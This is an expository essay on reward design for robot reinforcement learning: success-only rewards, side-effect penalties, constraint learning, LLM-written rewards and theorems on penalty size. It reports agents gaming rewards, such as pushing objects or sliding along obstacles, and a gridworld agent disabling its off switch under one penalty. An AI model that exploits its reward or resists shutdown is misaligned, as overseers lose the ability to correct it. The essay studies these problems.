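Unlike a human supervisor, a rule that checks only where the object ended up can't count a breakage as a failure.

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, also used a rule to label success. Their system runs eight attempts from the same starting scene and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

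If six attempts succeed and two fail, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. Training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If a robot knocked over a glass during one of the six successful attempts, every action in that attempt still gets +0.58, including the one that knocked over the glass. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) calls this kind of reward "blind within an outcome".

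If all eight attempts succeed, every advantage is zero, and Li and colleagues' system discards the group. A robot that always succeeds in a scene therefore learns nothing more from it, however roughly it behaves.

The demonstrations offer some protection, because people who operate a robot arm tend to avoid breaking things, and a model that imitates them picks up some of their habits. Many algorithms preserve these habits by penalising the model for moving too far from its original policy. Li and colleagues removed that penalty, partly to save memory and partly because the penalty might stop the robot from discovering new behaviour. They also made the robot's choice of actions more random during training.

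Reinforcement learning greatly raised the success rate, the measure it was meant to improve. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, the average rose from 91.0% to 99.1%. When the model had seen only one demonstration of each task, the rate rose from 48.9% to 96.9%. On four tasks with real robot arms, it rose from 17.5% to 38.5%, although all the training took place in simulation.

The robot also learned a shortcut in a simulated task where it had to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the arm grasped the can, lifted it across and put it down, but after reinforcement learning it pushed the can into place. Li and colleagues named this "pushcut" and saw it again in a task that involved placing one object beside another. They explain that grasping and pushing earn equal reward if the object ends up in the right place.

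They present pushcut as a welcome discovery, and it probably is for a sealed can on an empty table. If the can were open or a glass were in the way, people might have good reasons to prefer lifting. The demonstrations reflected that preference but the reward didn't, so training could discard it. It is unclear whether pushing caused any harm in these experiments, because the results tables report success rates but not collisions, contact forces or spills.

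### Measuring the harm in successful attempts

Other researchers have started to measure what success rates leave out. *SafeStage* (2026) calls an attempt that completes the task in a dangerous way an "unsafe success". It warns that counting collisions is a poor measure for robot arms, which have to touch things to do their tasks.

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *SafeVLA-Bench* by setting physical limits. An attempt counts as unsafe if, for example, the contact force exceeds 200 newtons, the robot moves an object unrelated to the task by more than 5 millimetres, or it tilts an object it is carrying by more than 15 degrees. They dropped a limit when the task required breaking it, such as tilting a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

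On the LIBERO tabletop tasks, fifteen models had success rates above 90%, yet 18–28% of their attempts were unsafe. In a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38–56% of successful attempts broke at least one limit.

These figures don't show that reinforcement learning made the models rougher. Two of the models tested on LIBERO learned by reinforcement learning, and they stayed within the limits on 76.4% and 78.2% of attempts. Among the models that learned only by imitation and succeeded more than 90% of the time, the rate ranged from 72.0% to 82.0%. Fan and colleagues note that the models' training optimises either the accuracy of their actions or the final result, and neither directly measures force or tilt. To isolate the effect of a success-only reward, researchers would have to measure the same model's forces before and after reinforcement learning.

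A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to testing the indifference argument. Fan and colleagues recorded 1,600 attempts by one model and assembled 607 pairs. Both attempts in a pair started from the same scene and succeeded, but only one stayed within the limits. They then trained the model to prefer the safer attempt. On average, the share of safe attempts rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The model could evidently have acted more gently with little loss of success, but a success-only reward gives both attempts in each pair the same score.

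The rates depend heavily on where the limits are set. Raising the force limit from 200 to 500 newtons lowers the average share of successful kitchen attempts that are unsafe from 46% to 26%. Simulated forces are also imprecise, especially in brief impacts. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful attempt by every model broke a limit, so the problem may lie with the task or the limit. In a small test on a real robot arm, 4 of 26 successful attempts were unsafe. Twenty-six successes are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result shows that the problem also occurs outside simulators.

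### When efficient behaviour is also gentle

One might object that a robot which pursues its goal efficiently will usually be gentle anyway, because collisions waste time, dropped objects have to be picked up again, and violent movements are hard to control. *SmoothVLA* (2026) similarly argues that smooth motion helps a robot succeed, since jerky motion can demand more torque than the motors can deliver and add noise to sensor readings. Fan and colleagues' data also offer some support. On the tabletop and kitchen tasks, 58% of failed attempts broke a limit, compared with 22% of successful ones.

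The objection is right whenever the harm also costs the robot enough reward. Suppose a collision ended the delivery robot's trip halfway, so that it never received the 100 points for arriving. The average returns would then be

short route: 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × (−2) = 86.2

long route: 0.995 × 92 + 0.005 × (−4) ≈ 91.5

The robot would learn to take the long route, although its reward would still include no term for collisions. But if a collision delayed it by only 10 steps, the short route would return 95 on average and the long one about 92, so the robot would go back to the short route.

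This protection depends on how much the collision hinders the robot, which may have little to do with how badly it hurts the person. A heavy robot loses less speed than a light one when it hits somebody, so the reward gives it less incentive to avoid the collision, even though it is likely to do more damage.

Whether collisions keep an agent from reaching its goal also depends on the simulator. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) examined six published agents that follow spoken-style directions through simulated buildings, such as to go past the table and stop at the door. Simulators for this task commonly let an agent slide along an obstacle after hitting it, so a collision does little to hinder the agent. With sliding allowed, 38.5–56.8% of successful episodes included contact with an obstacle. When the researchers made obstacles block the agent instead, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage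 points, so many of the original successes had evidently relied on sliding.

Training with obstacles that block movement would encourage a robot to avoid walls and furniture. It would do less to discourage collisions with people, who may step aside or fall over when hit, leaving the robot's path clear.

A higher success rate does not reliably make a robot safer. Fan and colleagues compared five models on the same kitchen scenes. The models' success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of successes that broke a limit stayed between 45.5% and 47.5%. As a result, 37.7% of the most successful model's attempts reached the goal but broke a limit, nearly twice the 20.0% for the least successful model.

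## Deciding which actions to penalise

The engineers could raise w above zero, so that the delivery robot loses points whenever it hits someone. This works only if they think of collisions in advance and the program that calculates the reward can detect them. A simulator can report every contact, but on a real robot, a bumper at ankle height won't register a parcel hitting someone's elbow.

That penalty wouldn't cover other harms, such as scraping a wall or leaving a fire door open. Researchers have tried several ways to add the missing penalties, but all of them depend on information from people.

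### Listing harms by hand

Most engineers write the list of actions to penalise themselves. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 92% of practitioners relied on tuning rewards by hand and 89% reported suboptimal rewards.

*AnyBipe* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for training two-legged robots that checks policies for many of the usual safety problems. A policy fails if the robot falls, hits itself, or exceeds its torque or joint limits. The policy gets a warning for high contact forces at the feet, abrupt changes between commands, high total torque or a torso that leans too far.

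Each penalty in a reward function is a term that the program subtracts at every step. A torque term is often the sum of the squared motor torques, and a joint-limit term measures how far each joint has gone past its limit. A contact term might count touches by parts of the body that should touch nothing. Many engineers penalise the change between successive commands as a simpler substitute for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

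All eight items in the AnyBipe check concern the robot's own body. They protect bystanders from a robot that falls over, but none measures whether the robot has walked into someone.

Rewards for robot arms more often account for the arm's surroundings. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses a reward with eight terms, including a collision penalty, for a simulated arm that reaches past pillars. The collision test covers only the end-effector, the working tip of the arm, so the reward would not penalise an elbow that swept through a pillar.

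A penalty can also discourage actions that the task requires. In *Trajectory First* (2025), a simulated robot had to press a button. When the researchers greatly increased the collision penalties, an existing learning method produced policies that never touched the button.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues accept that explicit penalties can be enough for a narrow set of environments, but doubt that the approach will scale to more complex and varied ones, because it takes so much human input.

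### A separate cost needs the same list

Engineers can instead leave the reward alone and record harm as a separate cost. In a constrained MDP, the robot maximises its expected return while keeping its expected total cost below a limit, so engineers don't have to decide how many steps a collision is worth.

Replacing penalties with constraints doesn't solve the problem of omitted harms, because designers still have to decide which harms to include in the cost function. If the function assigns zero cost to breaking a vase, the robot can break any number of vases and still satisfy a cost limit of zero. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) write of constrained MDPs in *Conservative Agency* that "we may not assume we can specify all relevant constraints".

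### Penalising side effects in general

A more general approach is to penalise the robot for any change it makes to its surroundings. The engineers supply a way to predict what would have happened otherwise, a measure of change and a weight, and the method uses these to calculate a penalty for each action.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed a measure called relative reachability, the average reduction in the robot's ability to reach each possible state. Suppose the robot could reach all 10 states of a tiny world if it did nothing. If it pushes a crate into a corner and can then reach only 6, the penalty is 4/10 times the weight. An older measure depended only on whether the robot could return to a reference state, so it gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

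Attainable utility preservation, the method in *Conservative Agency*, measures changes in the robot's ability to earn other rewards. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and the robot receives

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / ΣQᵢ(s, nothing)

Here R is the task reward and λ is the weight. Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the robot could earn from auxiliary reward i if it took action a in state s and then maximised that reward. Once a crate is stuck in a corner, the robot can't earn any reward that requires the crate to be elsewhere, so many of the Qᵢ values change at once. In small simulated worlds, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to discourage side effects.

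The formula also penalises finishing the task. In these tests, reaching the goal earned 1 and ended the episode, after which the robot could earn no auxiliary rewards. Every Qᵢ(s, a) was therefore zero, the fraction was 1, and the net reward for finishing was 1 − λ. With λ = 0.67 the robot gained 0.33 by finishing, but with λ above 1 it never finished.

### Choosing a baseline

These penalties compare the state of the world with a baseline, such as the state in which the robot started. Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting-state baseline in a gridworld, a simulated map of squares, where a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer ate the sushi, the robot could no longer return the world to its starting state, so under both relative reachability and attainable utility penalties it learned to take the dish off the belt. Without a penalty, it left the dish alone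 most of the time.

The penalty can also compare the current state with the one that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing since the start. In a second gridworld, the robot earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it reached the end and broke. Because the vase would have broken without the robot, an intact vase counted as a change. With several versions of the penalty, the robot collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. If the delivery robot's trips continued after it reached the door, it would have a similar incentive to carry the parcel back to the dock.

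Turner and colleagues instead compared each action with doing nothing for that one step. This removes the incentive to undo the task, but also any incentive to prevent a delayed accident. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase. The robot is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, and shutting the door afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty.

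Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car then adds no penalty, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. A two-legged robot that stops controlling its motors will probably fall over, so doing nothing is a better baseline for a wheeled delivery robot than for a humanoid.

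### Penalties on changes that people want

Some tasks require irreversible changes. A robot can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, as Krakovna and colleagues point out. A large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while a penalty smaller than that reward still deters the robot from breaking a vase to save a few steps.

This balance fails when the harmful change is smaller than the harmless one. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller receives a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. The controller might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. A high penalty weight would shut the plant down, and a low one would still favour the toxic reaction.

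One response is to penalise only losses, as *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) does. Turner and colleagues penalised gains too, because a robot that prevents people from switching it off gains the ability to earn more reward, and a penalty on losses wouldn't discourage that. Krakovna and colleagues observed this in a gridworld where the baseline was doing nothing from the start. The robot disabled its off switch when the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties counted only losses, but not when they counted all changes.

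The evidence for these methods comes from gridworlds, not physical robots. The largest test, reported in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), used SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die on a large grid. Across four tasks, an agent using attainable utility preservation caused between 28% and about 75% of the side effects that an ordinary learner caused. It earned at least as much reward as the ordinary learner on three tasks and less on the fourth. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

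The methods are hard to scale up to a building. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, so it has to compare 100 million pairs in a world with 10,000 states. The state must also record the harm for the penalty to reflect it. If the delivery robot's state includes people's positions but not their injuries, and somebody gets up after a collision and walks on, the robot can still reach every recorded state it could reach before, so the penalty for hurting them would be zero.

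*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation by allowing any scoring function in place of the Q-values and adjusting λ during operation, with formal guarantees on the rate of violations. Someone must still choose a scoring function that reflects the harms that matter.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe in *Inverse Reward Design* that engineers write a reward with particular environments in mind. Their method takes the written reward, a model of the training environment and a set of possible intended rewards. It then gives each possible reward a probability, based on how well a robot following the written reward would have scored under that possible reward in training.

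"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass, but forgets that lava exists. Suppose there are three candidates for the intended reward, which give lava −10, 0 and +10 points and are otherwise identical. On a training map without lava, all three lead to the same behaviour, so the written reward provides no evidence about which one the engineer meant. The robot therefore plans for the worst case, −10, and goes around the lava.

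Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in gridworlds where lava covered 5% of the test map and none of the training map. The robot avoided the lava even when it had no lava detector, only 50 numerical features for each square. All methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because there was no label for lava.

Whether this method would help the delivery robot depends on where its engineers developed the reward. If they had only an empty building in mind, the missing collision penalty would not be evidence that they approved of collisions, and the robot would probably keep away from people. But the method would fail if they developed the reward in a building full of people. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, it assumes that the written reward is correct for the training environment, so it would treat the short route, collisions included,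 as roughly what the engineers wanted.

Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would stay away from an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. A delivery robot in a new building might similarly refuse to cross a carpet. Their method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features and must solve a planning problem during inference, which makes it hard to use in complex environments.

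### Learning constraints from people

People often act on rules they haven't written down. If human couriers always took the long route, an algorithm could infer that something on the short route was off limits.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how to infer a cost function from expert demonstrations and a known task reward. The algorithm first trains a policy on the reward alone. It then forbids the places that the policy visits but the experts avoid, retrains the policy under that constraint, and repeats both steps until the policy reproduces the demonstrations.

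The algorithm needs a known reward because many combinations of rewards and constraints could explain the same demonstrations. The couriers might avoid the short route because it is dangerous or because they prefer the view on the long one. If the reward omits the view, the algorithm will turn that preference into a constraint. The route alone also isn't enough to determine whether the couriers were avoiding the corridor or a person who happened to be in it. The algorithm can't learn about a hazard that never came up in the demonstrations.

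People can teach a robot which actions are unsafe by correcting it as it acts. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) reports a user study in which a system learned a safety constraint from people's directional corrections to a real Franka robot arm. The system needed fewer corrections than in a similar simulated task, perhaps because people could see the real arm's motion better and the constraint was easier to learn. But learning sometimes failed. Most participants had never operated a robot, and some of their corrections were too cautious or had little effect. Noisy signals and delays may also have contributed.

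In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), the robot chooses when to ask for feedback and what kind to request, such as approval, a correction or a demonstration. A classifier uses the answers to predict whether each action in other situations has no side effect, a mild one or a severe one. The penalties are 0, 5 and 10 respectively.

The rules the system uses to interpret each kind of feedback can introduce errors. After a correction, it marks every other action in that situation as unacceptable, including some that the person might have been happy with. If people only approve or disapprove, it treats breaking a vase on a carpet as severely as breaking one on a hard floor. When it uses gaze, it labels an action acceptable if the result is where the person is looking, so it might wrongly label an action acceptable when someone is watching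 a vase in alarm.

Anand and Saisubramanian assumed that feedback is immediate and accurate, and tested their system only in simulation. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) identifies uncertainty in human data as the key challenge for methods that learn from human feedback, and notes that the options people see can affect their preferences.

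### Asking a language model

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about broken vases and injured people, so it might suggest penalties for harms that an engineer forgot. In the DrEureka experiment, a safety instruction led GPT-4 to write a much better reward, but people wrote that instruction.

In *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) improved the search for rewards without adding a measure of harm. On 20 simulated two-handed tasks, their system beat Eureka on 9, matched it on 5 and did slightly worse on 6. The system keeps a table of the variables each reward used and divides credit for task success among them. As in Eureka, a variable gets no credit for preventing damage that doesn't affect task success.

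The same system uses a language model to resolve conflicts between a user's description of a task and an expert's code for measuring success. If no success measure exists, the model can write one. This saves work, but the model may overlook harms too.

Yao and colleagues gave their language models explicit restrictions on contact forces, joint limits and torques. They also ran each selected policy through the safety check and returned any failures to the model, which revised the reward. They evaluated 240 policies for each of three robots, using language models available in early 2025.

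| Robot | Passed the basic check | Passed with no warnings |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 58.7% | 26.2% |
| Unitree H1 | 65.4% | 18.8% |
| Turin | 52.9% | 15.4% |

Between a third and a half of the policies failed the basic check, even though the prompts included safety restrictions. Newer language models would probably do better. The check was fairly reliable, since people who reviewed the policies in simulation accepted at least 94% of those that passed the basic version. But it could find only the problems it was written to detect. The check for P1, the only robot that Yao and colleagues tested in the real world, omitted self-collisions and high foot forces.

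Sadikoglu and colleagues explain that a four-legged robot told to trot might drag its hind legs, much as the Go1 dragged its feet in the DrEureka experiment, and still earn a high reward for moving forward. ROOT uses a video model to describe such faults from videos of each trained policy. A language model then uses the description, along with records of earlier attempts, to revise the reward. Gait accuracy averaged 51% on three simulated tasks. It fell to 11% without the records and to 2% with neither the records nor the video feedback.

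In tests on a real Unitree Go2, with 7 or 8 trials for each controller, a trotting policy moved with less joint jerk and smoother foot contacts than the manufacturer's controller. This is evidence that better rewards can produce gentler movement on a physical robot, but the study measured gait and style, not harm to people or objects.

Video models can miss serious faults even in the movement they are judging. A panel of three such models gave one competing method's trot an average score of 3.94 out of 5, although the trot's measured accuracy was 0%. Excessive force would probably be even harder to judge, because a gentle push and a painful one can look alike on video.

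ROOT also uses a language model to anticipate failures before training starts, which comes closest to having the model write the list of harms itself. None of the three studies measured how many harms such a list would miss. For the delivery robot, a current model would almost certainly list hitting a person as a harm, but the engineers would still need a sensor that detects the collision and a penalty large enough to change the route.

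## How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the delivery robot's engineers have listed collisions as a harm and fitted a sensor that detects them. They still have to choose c, the number of points the robot loses each time it hits somebody. If c is large enough, the route with fewer collisions earns more points in total, and the algorithm that used to find the dangerous route finds the safer one. This is the best argument for dealing with safety through the reward, because the engineers change one number and then train the robot as usual.

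### Two thresholds for the delivery robot

With a penalty of c per collision, the average returns are

short route: 96 − 0.1c

long route: 92 − 0.005c

stay at the dock: 0

The long route has a higher expected reward than the short one when 0.095c exceeds 4, so the penalty c has to be more than about 42. Staying at the dock has a higher expected reward than the long route when 0.005c exceeds 92, so c has to be more than 18,400.

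| Penalty per collision | Short route | Long route | Stay | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 92 | 0 | Short |
| 20 | 94 | 91.9 | 0 | Short |
| 100 | 86 | 91.5 | 0 | Long |
| 1,000 | −4 | 87 | 0 | Long |
| 20,000 | −1,904 | −8 | 0 | Stay |

The upper threshold is more than 400 times the lower one, so the engineers don't need to set the penalty precisely. Penalties of 100 and 10,000 produce the same behaviour, and with either one the robot still hits somebody on about 5 trips in 1,000.

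Both thresholds depend on how likely the harm is, because the robot maximises its average return. A penalty incurred a hundredth as often has to be a hundred times as large to have the same effect on that average. If each route had a hundredth of the collisions, the penalty would have to exceed about 4,200 before the robot chose the long route, and 1.84 million before it stayed at the dock. A penalty of 1,000 would no longer be enough, and the robot would go back to the short route.

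That might be the right choice. If people in the building would give up 1,000 points to prevent one collision, then one collision in 1,000 trips loses them an average of 1 point per trip, and the short route saves 4 points. But if the engineers picked 1,000 because it looked large, the robot would switch routes without anyone deciding that it should. The engineers would also need thousands of test trips to measure the collision rate on either route.

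*No More Hand-Tuning Rewards* (Van Havermaet, Khaluf and Simoens, 2021) gives a similar example with three paths across a grid. Each step has a reward of −1, and some squares have a chance of ending the episode in an unsafe state. The table shows the average return of each path for three penalties. The failure rates in the headings follow from how fast the returns fall as the penalty rises.

| Penalty for the unsafe state | Risky path (87.5% fail) | Intended path (10% fail) | Cautious path (none fail) |
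|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −3.8 | −8 |
| 10 | −11.75 | −4.8 | −8 |
| 100 | −90.5 | −13.8 | −8 |

With no penalty the robot takes the risky path, and with a penalty of 100 it takes the cautious one. Van Havermaet and colleagues conclude that a designer has to know the right policy in advance to choose a penalty that produces it. This seems a little too pessimistic for their example, because the robot takes the intended path at any penalty between about 1 and 42. But a designer who doesn't know the risks and lengths of the paths can't work out that range, so their main complaint holds. Watanabe and Chanel, in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, similarly object that tuning a failure penalty gives a human operator only implicit control over the trade-off between safety and efficiency.

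### A theorem for robots that can avoid failure

The trade-off disappears if the robot can do its job without any risk of failure. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues prove that, in that case, a large enough penalty makes the best policy perfectly safe, and raising the penalty further does no harm.

The theorem concerns two problems. In the constrained problem, the robot has to find the policy with the highest return among those that never enter the failure set, which for the delivery robot means never hitting anybody. In the penalised problem, the robot may use any policy, but if it enters the failure set, it loses p points and the episode ends. The theorem states that for every penalty above some finite threshold p\*, all the optimal policies of the penalised problem are safe and are also optimal for the constrained problem.

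The proof compares the states inside the viability kernel, where the robot can still avoid failure, with those outside it. Once the robot leaves the kernel, it will fail whatever it does. Suppose that this takes at most T steps. The robot can collect some reward on the way, but at most

M = R × (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ)

where R is the highest reward available for a single step outside the kernel. The penalty arrives after at most T steps, so discounting leaves at least γᵀp of it. The value of any state outside the kernel is therefore at most M − γᵀp, and the engineers can push this as low as they like by raising p.

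Inside the kernel, the robot can always follow a safe policy, which never incurs the penalty, so the value of a state there can't fall below that policy's return, however large p becomes. Let m be the lowest value of any state in the kernel under the best safe policy.

Any policy that starts inside the kernel and eventually fails must at some point take an action that leads out of the kernel. Replacing that action, and everything after it, with safe behaviour leaves the earlier rewards unchanged. If p is large enough, the rewards from that point on are higher, so the original policy wasn't optimal. Only safe policies can then be optimal, and because none of them incurs the penalty, the best of them is the one with the highest task return.

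The replacement action might earn less immediate reward than the unsafe one. Let g be the largest possible difference. The threshold is then

p\* = (M + g/γ − m) × 1/γᵀ

This is a sufficient penalty, calculated from worst cases. In many problems a smaller one would work too.

### The effect of delay

The factor 1/γᵀ can dominate the formula. It offsets the discounting of a penalty that arrives T steps after the mistake that made failure inevitable. For a failure 100 steps away, the factor is about 2.7 if γ is 0.99 and about 37,600 if γ is 0.9. A robot that chooses 50 actions a second takes 100 steps in two seconds, so delays this long are ordinary.

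If every reward is between 0 and 1 and the worst state in the kernel has a value of 0, the formula gives these thresholds.

| Longest time to failure | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 13 | 23 |
| 100 steps | 177 | about 418,000 |

Massiani and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where the losses stop. If it drives off the near edge, it earns 1 point per unit of time while it falls, and then breaks. The shelf takes 5 units of time to cross, and a discount reduces rewards to 37% of their value for each unit of delay. In their exact solution, the penalty for breaking has to exceed about 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 unit and about 295 if it lasts 5.

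A more far-sighted robot usually needs a smaller penalty, but not always. If the fall lasts 1 unit and rewards lose value five times as fast, the threshold rises from 4.4 to about 59. If they lose value a tenth as fast, the threshold also rises, to about 5.4, because the robot gives more weight to the points it would lose by crossing the whole shelf, which makes falling look better by comparison.

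They conclude that engineers should penalise failure as early as possible. If one doomed state leads to another, it is better to penalise the first. Engineers would therefore penalise the delivery robot when it becomes too fast to stop in time, rather than when it hits somebody. This is difficult because engineers rarely know exactly where the viability kernel ends.

### Task rewards that raise the threshold

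The task reward also affects how large the penalty has to be. Massiani and colleagues calculated the required penalty for a simplified satellite with a small thruster. The satellite's task is to stay at a certain distance from the planet, and it fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. The discount factor γ is 0.6.

If the satellite earned 1 point for holding that position and 0 otherwise, any penalty above zero was enough. It could reach the target from every state in the kernel but from no state outside it, so it had no task reward to gain by leaving.

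The researchers then gave the satellite 1 point whenever it was near the right distance, whatever its speed. This is a natural way to make a reward denser, but it also rewards a satellite that is passing through the target area too fast to avoid disaster. The necessary penalty rose to 111, more than a hundred times the largest reward. With a third reward, which took points away for high speed and for using the thruster, the necessary penalty was 136. In some states where the satellite could still avoid disaster, it had to lose points to do so, and with a smaller penalty some of those states had lower values than states where disaster was unavoidable.

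Only positive rewards outside the kernel and negative rewards inside it can raise the threshold. The delivery robot's −1 per step can do so because the robot receives it even while driving safely inside the kernel. If a collision ended the trip, it would also end these losses, so a robot far from the door would have a small incentive to crash.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to deterministic dynamics, in which the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. It also assumes that the robot starts inside the kernel and that there is a limit T on how long it can postpone failure after leaving the kernel. Without that limit, the robot could postpone failure for so long that discounting made the penalty negligible, and no finite penalty would be enough for every state.

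Some standard models violate the second assumption even though real machines satisfy it. For example, a common model of two-legged walking has states in which a fall is unavoidable but takes infinitely many steps. Massiani and colleagues point out that this doesn't match experience. Numerical studies of similar models suggest that if a walker can avoid falling, it can come to a stop within two steps. Massiani and colleagues argue that engineers can keep the simple model for control and still assume a limited time to failure when choosing the penalty.

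The theorem is about optimal policies, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find one. It also treats the value of each state separately, but a neural network that lowers its estimate for one state usually changes its estimates for similar states too. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still ensures safety in that case.

Some algorithms deliberately keep the robot's actions partly random. Soft actor-critic (SAC), for example, adds a bonus for randomness to the objective, so even its optimal policy gives unsafe actions some probability. *Viability of Future Actions* extends the theorem to these objectives. A large enough finite penalty makes unsafe actions as unlikely as the engineers want, but it can't rule them out.

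### Why the delivery robot's penalty has an upper limit

In the theorem, the engineers can raise the penalty from 1,000 to a billion without affecting what the robot does, because the best policy never incurs it. In the delivery example, the robot incurs the penalty on 0.5% of trips by the long route, so raising it lowers the return of the policy the engineers want. A penalty above 18,400 stops all deliveries.

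If the engineers insisted on zero risk, staying at the dock would be the only acceptable policy. Any penalty above 18,400 would produce it, as in the theorem. The penalty has an upper limit only because people want their parcels and will accept some risk to get them.

Massiani and colleagues expect the theorem to carry over to random disturbances if engineers replace the viability kernel with the set of states from which the robot can avoid failure whatever disturbances occur. If no such states exist, they expect penalties to make the best policy worse at its task. They recommend a limit on risk instead, although this raises other problems.

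One way to remove the upper limit is to penalise only the harm that exceeds an agreed level. Suppose the engineers accept collisions on 0.5% of trips and subtract κ times the amount by which the robot's average number of collisions per trip exceeds 0.005. The long route meets this level exactly, so it returns 92 whatever κ is. The short route returns 96 − 0.095κ. The robot therefore takes the long route whenever κ exceeds about 42, and it never retreats to the dock, however large κ is.

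This is called an exact penalty, because a finite weight gives exactly the same solutions as the constraint it replaces. Zhang, Shen and colleagues use one to choose each policy update in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They prove that the weight is sufficient if it is at least as large as the biggest Lagrange multiplier for that update. A Lagrange multiplier can be understood as the extra return the robot could earn for each unit the engineers relaxed the limit. If they allowed slightly more than 0.5% collisions, the robot could occasionally take the short route and would gain about 42 points for each additional collision, which is why the threshold for κ is also 42.

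An unlimited weight still isn't practical. The algorithm has to estimate the effect of each update from trips it made under the old policy, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst-case error of this estimate grows in proportion to the weight, κ. Their algorithm therefore starts with a small weight and raises it step by step to a maximum. They report that learning was stable over a wide range of values.

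### The Minmax penalty

The threshold in *Safe Value Functions* depends on quantities that engineers rarely know. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) looked for a penalty that a robot could work out for itself, even in a random environment. They argue that engineers should improve the reward instead of adding a separate cost function, which can be just as hard to design.

The analysis covers tasks without discounting, in which every episode ends in either a safe state or an unsafe one. A policy counts as safe if it minimises the probability of an unsafe ending from every state. The probability doesn't have to be zero, so the definition also works where some risk is unavoidable.

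The formula uses two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. The controllability C measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, there is a state in which their probabilities of a safe ending differ most, and C is the smallest of these differences across all pairs. C is 1 if the robot's actions always determine the outcome and 0 if they make no difference, in which case no penalty can help.

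If Rₘᵢₙ and Rₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest task rewards for a single step, the robot should receive the following reward on entering an unsafe state:

the lower of Rₘᵢₙ and (Rₘᵢₙ − Rₘₐₓ) × D/C

They call this the Minmax penalty. The reasoning resembles the calculation for the delivery robot. Without the penalty, the returns of two policies can differ by at most about (Rₘₐₓ − Rₘᵢₙ) × D, because an episode lasts about D steps and the rewards at each step can differ by at most Rₘₐₓ − Rₘᵢₙ. A less safe policy is more likely to reach unsafe states, by a probability of at least C. The penalty multiplied by C therefore has to exceed the largest possible advantage in task reward.

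A small problem called a chain walk illustrates the formula. From the start, one action leads towards the goal and the other leads straight into an unsafe state, but each action has the opposite effect with probability p. On the way to the goal, the robot passes through one intermediate state. At each step there, it moves on with probability 1 − p and otherwise stays there. Every step earns a reward of −1.

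If p is 0, the robot can either reach the goal in two steps, for a return of −2, or enter the unsafe state in one step. If entering the unsafe state gives only the usual reward of −1, the best policy is to enter it immediately, because that ends the episode sooner. The penalty has to exceed 2 to make reaching the goal the better choice. The formula gives the same answer, since D is 2, C is 1 and the rewards range from −1 to 0.

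### Is the threshold exact?

The theorem in *ROSARL* states that, for any task reward, a penalty larger than the Minmax penalty makes every optimal policy safe and a smaller one makes the optimal policy unsafe. Engineers need the first claim. The second, which would make the threshold exact, is wrong as printed.

The chain walk itself provides a counterexample. If p is 0.25, D is still 2 but C falls to 0.5, so the Minmax penalty is 4. The returns for a penalty of c are

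towards the goal: −0.25c − 1.75

towards the unsafe state: −0.75c − 0.58

The safe action is better whenever the penalty c exceeds about 2.33. A penalty of 3 is therefore enough, although according to the theorem it should produce an unsafe policy.

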